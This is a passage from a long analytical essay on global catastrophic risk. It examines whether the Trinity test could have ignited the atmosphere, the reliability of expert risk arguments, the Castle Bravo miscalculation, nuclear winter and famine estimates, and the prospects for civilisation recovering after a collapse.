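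In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory asked what it would take to ignite the Earth on purpose. They found that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium as the oceans contain. The largest bomb ever exploded, a Soviet one in 1961, yielded 50 megatons.

### The "three in a million" figure

Popular accounts often claim that the scientists put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, written after she interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and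 that calculation showed the figures to be "slightly less".

Three in a million was therefore the most risk that Compton would accept, and Buck gave no separate estimate beyond "slightly less". Horgan quotes the odds as slightly less than one in three million, which is about a ninth of that. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the three-in-a-million figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* while warning that a nuclear explosion might still ignite the air or the sea.

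Bethe replied in 1976, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. He later told Horgan that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, and so had gone on worrying.

Nautilus doubts how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations from Compton repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. It is also hard to see how the physicists could have calculated such a number. LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss and gives no probability of ignition. To turn a safety factor of 1.6 into a probability, they would have had to estimate how likely they were to be wrong about the physics, and there is no sign that they did.

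Compton may well have told Buck that he had set a limit. If he did, that is evidence of how much risk to everyone on Earth one senior scientist thought acceptable. With today's population of about 8 billion, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means about 24,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. But the three-in-a-million figure is too poorly documented to use as an estimate of the danger.

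### Whether it was a near-miss

The Trinity test could not have ignited the atmosphere, so it was not a near-miss. The air would not have burned even if Bethe had made a mistake in his calculation or never done it. The solar storm of 2012 missed the Earth only because of its timing, but no change in the timing of Trinity or the people involved would have made any difference. So the first premise of the argument from near-misses, that catastrophe would have followed if one small thing had gone differently, is false for Trinity.

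Any thin margin of safety lay in what the scientists knew and how they made decisions. We would want to know whether Teller's colleagues would have recognised the danger if it had been real, and whether they would then have stopped.

The record is partly reassuring. Someone thought of the danger three years before the test, his leader took it seriously enough to cross half the country, and able colleagues began checking it. But we can't infer from it how often the same group would have missed a real danger, because there was none to find.

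It is even harder to judge whether they would have stopped. Compton recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. But by July 1945 the United States had spent close to $2 billion on the bomb. Clear proof of danger would surely have halted the test, but if the result had been ambiguous, there would have been strong pressure to go ahead.

Stopping the American project would not have removed the danger either. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that if Teller had been right, a secret German programme could have set off the same disaster. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg about a similar danger, whether a fission reaction might continue without limit, and getting no final answer. Hitler was displeased at the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing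 star, though he also joked about it. Nautilus attributes Germany's failure to build a bomb to its scientists' doubts that they could finish one in time to affect the war, rather than to this fear.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Bethe was right that ignition is either possible or impossible, but someone who does not know which can reasonably assign it a probability, as a doctor does when unsure whether a patient has a disease. For the physicists of 1945, that probability depended mostly on how likely they were to have made a mistake.

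Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, call attention to this kind of argument error. An expert's calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe on the assumption that the argument is sound. But the theory may be false, the model may leave something out, or someone may have slipped in the arithmetic. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

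P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it isn't.

Suppose an argument, if sound, puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, to the overall chance of catastrophe. The total is therefore about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the argument's figure. More precise work that lowered that figure to 1 in a trillion would leave the total almost unchanged.

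A separate argument for the same conclusion would help much more. If it also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and flaws in the two arguments were independent, the total risk would fall to about 1 in 90 million. But like the command centres above Petrov, it would add little protection against an error it shared with the first argument.

The physicists argued that no bomb could heat enough air to a high enough temperature, and that hot air would lose energy faster than it gained it. These arguments were partly separate. A mistake about how easily nitrogen fuses might have undermined the second but would have left most of the first intact. An unknown way for air to burn could have undermined both, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller conceded in LA-602 that one might exist.

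Ord and colleagues took their test case from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some critics feared might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that in a talk on such dangers, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Physicists may be right to consider a disaster that improbable if their reasoning is sound. But nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake, so we learn little from the figure about how much risk remains.

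The formula can also make a harmless activity look dangerous. The value of P(X|not A) matters as much as the chance of a flaw, and a bad argument often has a true conclusion. A mistake in a proof that kettles cannot destroy the world does not make kettles dangerous. Bethe had some evidence besides the nuclear calculations that the atmosphere would not ignite. The elements common in air and water are also common in stars, and if they reacted readily at up to 20 million degrees, the stars would have used them up or burned much more brightly. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because physicists' knowledge of temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

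Compton's reported limit of three in a million would have been demanding under this formula. If a flawed argument had left a 1 in 1,000 chance of ignition, the scientists would have needed the chance of a flaw to be below 0.3 per cent. If it had left a 1 in 100 chance, they would have needed the chance of a flaw to be below 0.03 per cent.

### The Castle Bravo test

American weapon scientists made a serious mistake in a similar kind of calculation for a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, which they tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. They expected a yield of 5 megatons but got 15, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

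The bomb's main fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to contribute energy and lithium-7 to do nothing, so they had removed much of the lithium-7. But the explosion produced fast neutrons, which can split lithium-7 and release tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. According to Ord, the remaining lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. Fallout spread over a much larger area than anyone had planned for, reaching inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

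Ord points out that the scientists had worked on the Bravo calculation for much longer than on the ignition problem, and that by 1954 they knew more about fusion. He thinks a group deciding whether to risk igniting the atmosphere should have less than a 1 per cent chance of making a major error, and the Bravo mistake makes him doubt that this group's chance was that low.

The comparison has some force, because the Bravo designers dismissed a reaction that turned out to matter most. Pessimistic assumptions about the reactions included in a calculation do not protect against one that is left out. If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had underestimated the energy gained from fusion by a factor of three, as the Bravo designers underestimated their bomb's yield, a safety factor of 1.6 would not have been enough.

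But the Bravo designers wanted the most accurate estimate of the yield, so they could err in either direction. LA-602 was meant to find an upper limit on the danger, so its assumptions all overstated the risk. An error of a factor of three would also have barely affected the other barriers to ignition, because the Trinity bomb was too weak by a factor of at least hundreds of thousands. Ord chose Bravo because it went wrong, so it does not show how often weapon scientists made such mistakes. It shows that experts of this calibre could overlook something important, but not that they were likely to have done so in 1945.

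### How well the scientists managed the risk

Ord gives the scientists credit for taking Teller's worry seriously, which he thinks some teams would not have done. But he criticises the wartime secrecy, which prevented the outside review that an ordinary academic paper receives. The scientists also wanted the bomb for their country, which gave them a motive to find it safe. And he questions whether a few people in one nation had the right to decide for everyone else that they had checked enough.

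He suggests two measures that might have helped. The project could have appointed a "red team" to make the strongest case against proceeding, including the case that even a small remaining chance of ignition was too much. It could also have asked a separate group of physicists to analyse the problem without seeing the first group's answer. Both seem practical even under wartime secrecy, because the project already employed physicists at several sites.

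A defender of the scientists can reply that they did much of this informally. Teller had reason to defend his own idea, but Bethe set out to refute it and succeeded. Konopinski then worked through the problem again. In the written version, they deliberately exaggerated the danger and still concluded that the air would not burn. Other physicists supported Bethe when he defended this conclusion publicly in 1946 and again after Dudley's article in 1975. Later measurements and calculations strengthened the case.

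That is a good answer to the charge of recklessness but a weaker one to Ord's complaint about procedure, because most of the outside scrutiny came after the test, too late to prevent anything. Being right about nitrogen doesn't prove that the procedure was reliable either. But informal checks did take place, and Ord, who was looking for lessons for people developing technologies such as AI, had no evidence that they had missed anything.

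In his 1946 article, Bethe allowed for an error in the argument, granting that some scientists might see a remote chance that theoretical physics was wrong on some point. But he thought there was an "immeasurably greater danger" that nations would fight an atomic war before settling their differences.

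## What a nuclear war would do to food, climate and population

Bethe feared an atomic war far more than a burning atmosphere. The argument from near-misses works only if he was right, because its fourth premise is that the catastrophe would have crippled or ended civilisation. A large nuclear war would certainly ruin the countries that fought it. Whether it would also ruin other countries depends on the fires, smoke, cold, failed harvests and hunger that follow the explosions. Researchers have measured the effects of the explosions directly, but know the later steps mostly from models.

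### Explosions, blackouts and broken supplies

The best evidence on blast, heat and radiation comes from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and more than 2,000 test explosions. The Hiroshima bomb yielded 15 kilotons, and most long-range weapons today exceed 100. One 100-kiloton explosion could devastate a city for several kilometres around, according to the *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), held by Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. No health service could cope, partly because doctors and nurses would be among the casualties, as they were in 1945.

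The direct death toll depends on the number of weapons and their targets. A 2022 study of famine after nuclear war, by Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues in *Nature Food*, used estimates of 27 million direct deaths from 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on Indian and Pakistani cities, and 360 million from a war in which the United States and its allies fought Russia. The second figure is about 5 per cent of the world's population in 2010, the year of the study's population data.

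Survivors in the bombed countries would also lose electricity, fuel, transport and factories. In *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a submission to a United Nations panel, Jehn (2026) cites research suggesting that shortages of fertiliser, pesticides and other farm supplies could cut harvests by up to 70 per cent, partly on top of any losses from cold. Countries that were not bombed would also face shortages if they imported these goods. The evidence for these effects comes from ordinary blackouts and trade disputes, when most of the world was still working and could send help.

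### From burning cities to cold summers

The heat of a nuclear explosion starts fires, and the blast starts more by breaking buildings open. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge, as they did in Hiroshima, into a firestorm, a single blaze whose rising hot air draws in wind from all sides.

The height the smoke reaches matters as much as the amount. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Black soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, so the smoke keeps rising after the fire has gone out.

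Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss*, modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each exploded 50 bombs of 15 kilotons, and assumed that it produced about 5 million tonnes of soot. In their model, the amount of soot in the stratosphere took 8.7 years to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting level, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies. The difference matters to farmers because more than half of the soot would remain after five years at the slowest of these rates, but only about 29 per cent at the fastest.

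Researchers can check parts of this against large forest fires. Fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight lifted it higher and winds carried it around the world for months. This confirms that soot keeps rising once it reaches the stratosphere, but not how much soot a burning city would send there. The forest fires sent up at most 0.02 million tonnes, 250 times less than Mills and colleagues assumed.

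Soot would also damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a war producing 5 million tonnes of soot would cause up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over the following century, far fewer than the estimated deaths from famine.

### How many people would starve

Xia and colleagues linked climate, crop and fishery models. The climate model calculated how a given amount of soot would change temperature, rain and sunlight across the world. The researchers fed those changes into the fishery model and the crop model, which simulated maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. They then combined the results with national food statistics to estimate how many calories each country would have in the second year after the war.

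The study covered six amounts of soot. In the smallest case, temperatures over farmland would fall by up to 1.5°C, and in the largest by up to 14.8°C. For comparison, the world as a whole was about 5°C colder in the last ice age. Crop calories would fall by 7 per cent over the first five years in the smallest case, more than any drop since records began in 1961. In the largest case, they would be down by around 90 per cent three to four years after the war. Wild sea fish would not fill the gap, since they provide only about 0.5 per cent of the world's calories.

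The first five rows of the table are for wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is for a war between the United States and Russia. Every row is based on the assumption that people eat half of the grain that farm animals would have eaten.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Direct deaths (millions) | Change in world food supply, year 2 | People without food at the end of year 2 (millions) |
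|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kt | 27 | +13.5% | 255 |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kt | 52 | −5.7% | 926 |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kt | 97 | −17.4% | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kt | 127 | −28.1% | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kt | 164 | −36.7% | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kt | 360 | −77.1% | 5,341 |

The last column is the source of the often-quoted claim that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. Xia and colleagues reached that figure by assuming that international food trade stops and stored food runs out in the first year. They also assumed that each country then gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can, and nothing to the rest.

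In the smaller wars, much of the food shortage comes from the end of trade. If trade stopped in a year with normal harvests, 94.8 per cent of people could be fed at that level and about 350 million could not. That is more than the 255 million in the first row, where animal feed diverted to people more than makes up for the lost crops.

In the second row, 926 million people starve although the world has only about 6 per cent less food, because the remaining food is in other countries. Shared equally, what was left after normal household waste would give each person roughly 2,150 kilocalories a day, which is enough to live on. Sharing would not be enough in the largest war, where it would give each person about 520 kilocalories a day.

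The study leaves out things that would make the famine worse, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, sudden killing frosts and radioactive contamination. It also leaves out things that would help, such as switching to hardier varieties, moving crops to warmer regions and producing new kinds of food. Nor does it subtract people killed in the war from the number who need to eat. So 5.3 billion is an estimate of how many would go unfed if the war produced 150 million tonnes of soot, governments closed their borders and farmers hardly adapted. Xia and colleagues took the soot figure from earlier work, and it is the most disputed number in the calculation.

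### The dispute over soot

*Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock and colleagues, 2007) revived the subject by arguing that even 100 small bombs could cool the world for years, because modern cities hold so much fuel and strong subtropical sunshine would lift the smoke. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018), a Los Alamos study of the same war, found only a small, short-lived cooling, mostly around the Arctic.

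The two groups roughly agreed on how much soot the fires would make. According to Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019), the Los Alamos figure was about 4 million tonnes, and the other group assumed 5 million. They disagreed about how high the smoke would rise. Reisner and colleagues simulated the fireball and the spreading fire in detail, and in their model most of the smoke stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Robock's group assumed firestorms that would carry most of it much higher.

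Robock and his colleagues replied that Los Alamos had modelled a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than the centre of Karachi or Mumbai, so no firestorm could form. Reisner's team then ran the model with denser fuel and reported that little more soot reached the stratosphere, because the fire ran short of oxygen. In support of Robock's side, other researchers have pointed out that water vapour in the smoke condenses as it rises, releasing heat that can push the smoke higher.

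Wagman and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, simulated the same war with a separate model of individual fire plumes. According to ZME Science, they found cooling of 1 to 1.5°C if dense city centres burned, but little or none if the fires were in suburbs. This suggests that each group may be roughly right about the kind of place it assumed would burn. An attack on crowded city centres would then be closer to Robock's case, and one on airfields and missile bases closer to Reisner's.

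Estimates of how much soot a nuclear war would send into the stratosphere differ enormously. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, a sceptical essay by a contractor for a charity that works on food after disasters, derives two figures from rival studies for each kiloton exploded on cities, and the higher is about 70 times the lower. For 100 bombs of 15 kilotons each, they give about 3.2 million and 0.05 million tonnes of soot.

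Even if the lower figure is right, a very large war would not be safe for everyone else. If that figure applied to 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons, all exploding on cities, they would put about 14 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, close to the second row of the table. This is a rough extrapolation, because Reisner and colleagues studied only a regional war and larger bombs burn cities differently.

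Critics accuse Robock's group of choosing pessimistic assumptions, while Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons and so has a possible conflict of interest. Jehn adds that the Los Alamos data and code are not easily available, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculations. But most of the studies that predict severe cooling use the same few sets of climate simulations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

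### What the reviews of 2025 and 2026 add

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review that the US Congress requested in 2021, traces the whole chain of effects from the explosions to the consequences for society. It did no new modelling and excluded fallout, which was outside its remit. The committee judged that the greatest uncertainties were about the fires (what modern cities contain, how rubble burns, and how much of the rising soot would be removed by rain) and about how people, markets and governments would react.

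The steps between those two are more certain. If a known amount of soot reached the stratosphere, physicists would be fairly confident that the surface would cool within weeks, but less sure by how much. The effect on crops is less certain, because models built to study gradual warming may fail when the light dims and the temperature falls abruptly.

The committee also thought that many earlier studies had assumed wars that were too large. It thought a country was more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it, and proposed that modellers take 2,000 warheads as a large war, 400 as a moderate one and 150 as a regional one. The US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons paid for the review, but the advice is reasonable. The last row of the table assumes that 4,400 warheads explode on cities, but all nine nuclear-armed states together had 4,012 deployed on missiles and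 aircraft in January 2026, according to figures from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI reported in IPS Noticias' *Potencias nucleares modernizan sus arsenales ante creciente tensión militar* (2026).

However, using fewer weapons would not necessarily reduce soot in proportion. In Xia and colleagues' scenarios, 250 weapons of 100 kilotons used on Indian and Pakistani cities produce 37 million tonnes of soot, about four times as much per weapon as in the war between the United States and Russia. An attacker who hit the densest cities first would produce most of the smoke with a fraction of the arsenal.

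A panel of 21 scientists may give a fuller answer in 2027. The United Nations set it up to examine the effects of a nuclear war over days, weeks and decades, in the first UN study of its kind since 1988. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists seven fields of research, from radiation to applied economics. The panel was still at work in November 2026, when Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) introduced a collection of papers from the Stockholm workshop.

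Much research remains to be done, according to Jehn's submission to the panel. Climate scientists routinely run the same scenario through many different models to see where they disagree, but nobody has organised this for nuclear winter. Researchers also keep finding new dangers. A 2026 study found that frost would reach deep enough into the ground to disrupt drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere, a problem that researchers had missed for four decades.

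### What could reduce the famine

The world stores enough food for roughly nine months, so careful rationing could carry many people past the first failed harvest. Xia and colleagues assume a war in mid-May, before the northern harvest, whereas a war in late September 1983 would have come after much of the grain had been harvested. That grain would have delayed shortages by a few months, but the cold would have lasted for years.

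People could also eat the crops now grown for animals. In the smallest war, the United States would have 71 per cent more food calories than it had in 2010 if Americans ate half of the grain their livestock would have eaten. But feed crops also fail in the cold, so in a war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot, the same measure would leave the country with 79 per cent fewer calories than in 2010.

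According to the sceptical essay, there would be enough food for everyone after a war that produced up to about 84 million tonnes of soot, if people ate all edible animal feed, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. The figure is approximate because it comes from a straight line drawn between two of Xia and colleagues' results. Equal sharing would also be very hard to achieve, since hundreds of millions of people are undernourished even now, when food is plentiful.

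Beyond that point, the world would need new sources of food. The engineer David Denkenberger and colleagues at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) have studied what they call resilient foods, which people could produce with little sunlight. Farmers could move cold-tolerant crops towards the equator and build simple greenhouses. Factories could grow edible bacteria on natural gas, or turn plant fibre into sugar.

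Seaweed looks especially promising because it grows fast and tropical seas would stay warm enough. Cooling at the surface would also mix the ocean more deeply and bring up nutrients. In a 2024 modelling study, Jehn and colleagues estimated that seaweed farms could supply the equivalent of 45 per cent of humanity's food needs within 9 to 14 months. Because seaweed contains a lot of iodine, people could eat only part of it directly, and much of it would replace animal feed and biofuel. In *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, Pham and colleagues (2022) worked out balanced diets from such foods for a nuclear winter with 150 million tonnes of soot.

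ALLFED's most hopeful result comes from a 2024 study by Morgan Rivers and colleagues, who modelled a severe nuclear winter in which trade continued and countries adapted quickly. They concluded that many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths were preventable. Xia and colleagues modelled closed borders and little adaptation. The two studies are compatible because they describe the best and worst ways governments might respond, and Jehn finds no research on which is more likely.

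There are reasons to expect an outcome closer to the worse case. During the rice crisis of 2007–08, exporting countries restricted sales to protect their own people, which drove up prices and led other exporters to impose restrictions too, although the world was not short of rice. After a nuclear war, food really would be short, several of the largest grain exporters would be among the countries attacked, and ports that have never needed icebreakers might freeze. Building seaweed farms and factories at record speed would also take steel, rope, fuel and electricity, and Pham and colleagues list damage to industry and trade among their main uncertainties.

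Some of the biology is also untested. Nobody has calibrated crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter, and researchers at Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED are still running the first trials in growth chambers. These foods could save a great many lives, but they are still mostly at the planning stage.

### Where food would still grow

The cold would reduce food production much more in some countries than in others. In the case with 47 million tonnes of soot, Russia would lose 89 per cent of its food calories and China 82 per cent, but India only 18 per cent, because it is warm enough to cool by several degrees and still grow crops. These figures count only the effects of soot, not the damage bombs would do to Indian farms and railways. The Nordic countries would be among the worst hit. In some models presented at the Stockholm workshop, their staple crops failed almost completely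 for up to five years.

Islands in the Southern Hemisphere have the best prospects because they are far from the likely targets and the sea around them cools slowly. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter* (2023), the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson looked for island nations that could feed themselves through a severe nuclear winter, then compared them on energy, manufacturing, government and other things a society needs to function. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu came out best. Xia and colleagues also found that Australia would keep most of its food supply even in the largest war they modelled, though their model relies on spring wheat, which grows better there in cooler weather.

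A country with enough food would not necessarily be safe. Boyd and Wilson's closer study of New Zealand found that it depends on imported fuel, medicines and machine parts, and warned that society there could break down quickly without preparation. Without diesel, a country may be unable to harvest or deliver the wheat it grows. Refugees from hungrier countries would probably arrive too. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production* (Wilson and colleagues, 2023) has since looked for the frost-resistant crops that would feed New Zealand from the least land if all trade stopped, even with Australia.

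### The arsenals of 1983 and today

If Petrov's alarm had led to war, the two sides would have fought with far larger arsenals than today's. The United States had about 23,000 warheads in 1983, according to its declassified figures, and outside experts estimate that the Soviet Union had around 36,000. The world total peaked later in the decade at over 70,000, according to *Extinction of the human species*. By January 2026 it had fallen to 12,187, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of them were on high alert.

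A war in 1983 would therefore have killed more people directly, especially in Europe, where both sides kept thousands of short-range weapons. Fallout would also have been heavier. But five times as many warheads would have caused less than five times as much cooling, because there are only so many large cities, and one that has already burned has little left to make soot. The National Academies committee also notes that once smoke is thick enough, adding more blocks less and less additional light.

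The leaders who might have had to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons in September 1983 had not yet heard the public warning about nuclear winter. Richard Turco and colleagues published the first study of it in *Science* three months later. Their main scenario was a war of 5,000 megatons, a total that would be hard to reach with today's smaller weapons.

In other ways the world is more exposed now than it was in 1983. The population has grown from about 4.7 billion to more than 8 billion, and many people live in countries that import much of their grain, fertiliser and fuel. A nuclear war today could therefore leave more people hungry than a larger one would have then.

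The fourth premise of the argument from near-misses therefore holds for the countries at war, since a full exchange in 1983 would have destroyed the United States, the Soviet Union and much of Europe as working societies. There is also a strong case that it would have caused unprecedented hunger in the rest of the world, because the loss of trade alone, or even a low amount of soot, would have left hundreds of millions without enough food. The evidence that billions would have died is weaker, because that outcome requires a great deal of soot to reach the stratosphere and governments to withhold food from other countries.

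The evidence is even weaker on whether civilisation would have collapsed, because the models stop too soon to show that. Most climate simulations of nuclear winter run for 15 to 20 years, by which time sunlight would have returned and the survivors would have either begun to rebuild or failed to.

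## Whether civilisation would recover from a collapse

Whether people would rebuild after a nuclear winter depends on what the survivors know, own and decide. The evidence comes from past disasters and from reasoning about what a technological society needs. Few people have studied the question. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (80,000 Hours) points out that no university has a department for it, and that governments have little incentive to plan for a future in which their country may no longer exist.

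### Shocks that societies absorbed

The Black Death killed between a quarter and half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and around a tenth of humanity, according to A Happier World, a video series that summarises *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by the philosopher William MacAskill. Europe's population took about two centuries to recover. But courts, churches and trade kept going, and the plague did little lasting harm to Europe's technology or economy. In 1351 England's Parliament passed a law to hold down labourers' wages, because the shortage of workers had allowed them to ask for more.

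Few other disasters killed as large a share of the world's people. The *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future* cite an estimate of more than 10 per cent for Genghis Khan's conquests, compared with 2.6 per cent for the Second World War, but note that figures for such early wars are very uncertain. The influenza of 1918–19 killed between 17 and 50 million people, or 1 to 3 per cent of humanity. Some cities had too few coffins and telephone operators, but railways and factories kept running, and the armies in France fought until the armistice.

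COVID-19 was much less deadly. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic directly or indirectly caused 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 0.2 per cent of humanity. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020, but supplies of food, water and electricity mostly held up, and researchers had vaccines ready within a year.

The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed around 140,000 people, roughly 40 per cent of those in the city, and destroyed or damaged nine in ten buildings. Within days a bank had reopened, water pumps were working and a few trains were running. The city regained its earlier population within about a decade.

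Hiroshima's recovery is weak evidence about a worldwide collapse, because the rest of Japan could send food, materials and workers. *End time economics*, an essay on the economic effects of nuclear war, suggests that even a single explosion could disrupt a key sector of a national economy and leave recovery uncertain despite outside help. However, Japan and Germany rebounded strongly after 1945.

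The pandemics killed people but left fields, tools and buildings intact. Most medieval Europeans also grew food, so a village could survive the loss of distant trade more easily than a modern city could. No known collapse has killed more than a fifth of humanity, so any forecast about a war that kills most people must go far beyond the historical record.

Recovery can be very slow even when neighbouring societies survive. Rome's population fell sharply in the fifth century and did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s.

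### Whether enough people would survive

The optimistic case begins with the number of survivors. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez considered disasters that kill 50, 90 and 99.99 per cent of humanity, leaving about 4 billion, 800 million and 800,000 people. Even in the worst of these, which combines a severe nuclear winter with biological weapons, she thought extinction within a generation fairly unlikely. She guessed that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000. By comparison, in the worst famine estimate for a war between the United States and Russia, roughly a fifth of humanity survives.

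A population can regrow from very few people. Rodriguez puts the minimum at 100 to 1,000 and cites research that traces today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews to about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

Survivors would also live in many separate groups, and humanity would die out only if all of them did. Suppose that 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance would be about 45 per cent, but Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group that large would be almost certain to die out.

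The groups' independence matters as much as that of the command centres above Petrov. If there is also a 1 in 100 chance that a single cause kills every group, such as a disease that reaches everyone, the chance of extinction rises from 1 in 3,000 to slightly more than 1 in 100. Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculation understates the danger if the groups' fates are linked, but she finds it very hard to think of a disaster that would be equally bad everywhere. A nuclear winter, for example, might end farming in the Northern Hemisphere, but not in all of the Southern.

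The survivors would then have to feed themselves. Rodriguez expects a violent struggle over supplies, after which the goods left in shops and stores would last the remaining people one to ten years. She calls this the grace period, a term from the scientist Lewis Dartnell, and thinks people could use it to learn to farm, fish or hunt.

One discouraging example is the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 trained and well-supplied men slowly died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that between 1 and 2 billion people today are subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow their own food. Even if half of them died and only a tenth of the rest could still get land, seed and tools, more than 50 million people could go on farming. But this estimate is for an unchanged climate. In a nuclear winter, many of those farmers would have to live on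 stored food, fish and hardier crops for up to a decade.

### Whether the survivors could rebuild

Humanity could survive a collapse and never recover. In a second paper, Rodriguez asked whether people who had fallen back to hunting and gathering would industrialise again. She wrote it in 2019 and 2020 and later published it as a rough draft, warning that some parts were likely to be substantially wrong.

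Farming would probably return. People in several parts of the world invented it independently within about 5,000 years of each other, after the last ice age ended. This suggests that inventing it depends more on a stable, mild climate than on luck.

The Industrial Revolution happened only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. This does not necessarily mean that industrialising again after a collapse would be hard, because trade already linked much of the world and British methods spread before other countries had time to develop their own. Some historians think that ancient Rome or Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising. Others think that Britain had an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention, though we cannot tell from a single case how rare that combination is.

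Unlike the first farmers, survivors could also melt down scrap metal, take apart old engines and read books. The world has about 2.6 million libraries. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 of them in countries that would probably escape a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where books can last for centuries.

James Conant, who had briefly thought that the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, worried about preserving civilisation's knowledge. After the war he asked Harvard's chief librarian, Keyes Metcalf, about microfilming the most important printed works and burying perhaps ten copies around the country. Metcalf drew up a rough plan for 500,000 volumes. They dropped the plan because news of it might cause panic and because libraries in university towns would probably survive anyway.

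People can lose knowledge even when they have examples in front of them. Europeans mostly stopped building in concrete for many centuries, although the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing in Rome. Islanders in Vanuatu lost the ability to build seagoing canoes and could no longer leave their island. Rodriguez thinks books would prevent most such losses, but accepts that much of the skill in medicine and science is hard to learn by reading.

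She also estimated how long recovery would take. She assumed that people starting from nothing would take 10,000 years on average to get from farming to industry, then guessed how much each part of the inheritance would speed this up. Multiplying these guesses together gives a recovery 3 to 90 times faster, taking 100 to 3,700 years. A more pessimistic starting point, which assumes that Britain industrialised unusually early, gives 1,000 to 33,000 years.

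Most of the speed-up comes from Rodriguez's guess that surviving institutions and values would make recovery five to ten times faster, which she calls very speculative. Without that guess, her other guesses imply a recovery at between about half and nine times the original speed, so recovery from her more hopeful starting point would take between 1,100 and 18,000 years.

Rodriguez put the odds of eventual recovery at between 97 and 99.99 per cent, but those odds depend little on how hard rebuilding would be. She compared the time recovery would take with a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, the likely upper limit for the genus *Homo*. At that rate, humanity has about a 98 per cent chance of lasting another 18,000 years. The calculation therefore treats recovery as certain if people survive long enough. It leaves out obstacles that might never go away and dangers that the survivors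 might create.

### Supply networks and unfamiliar shocks

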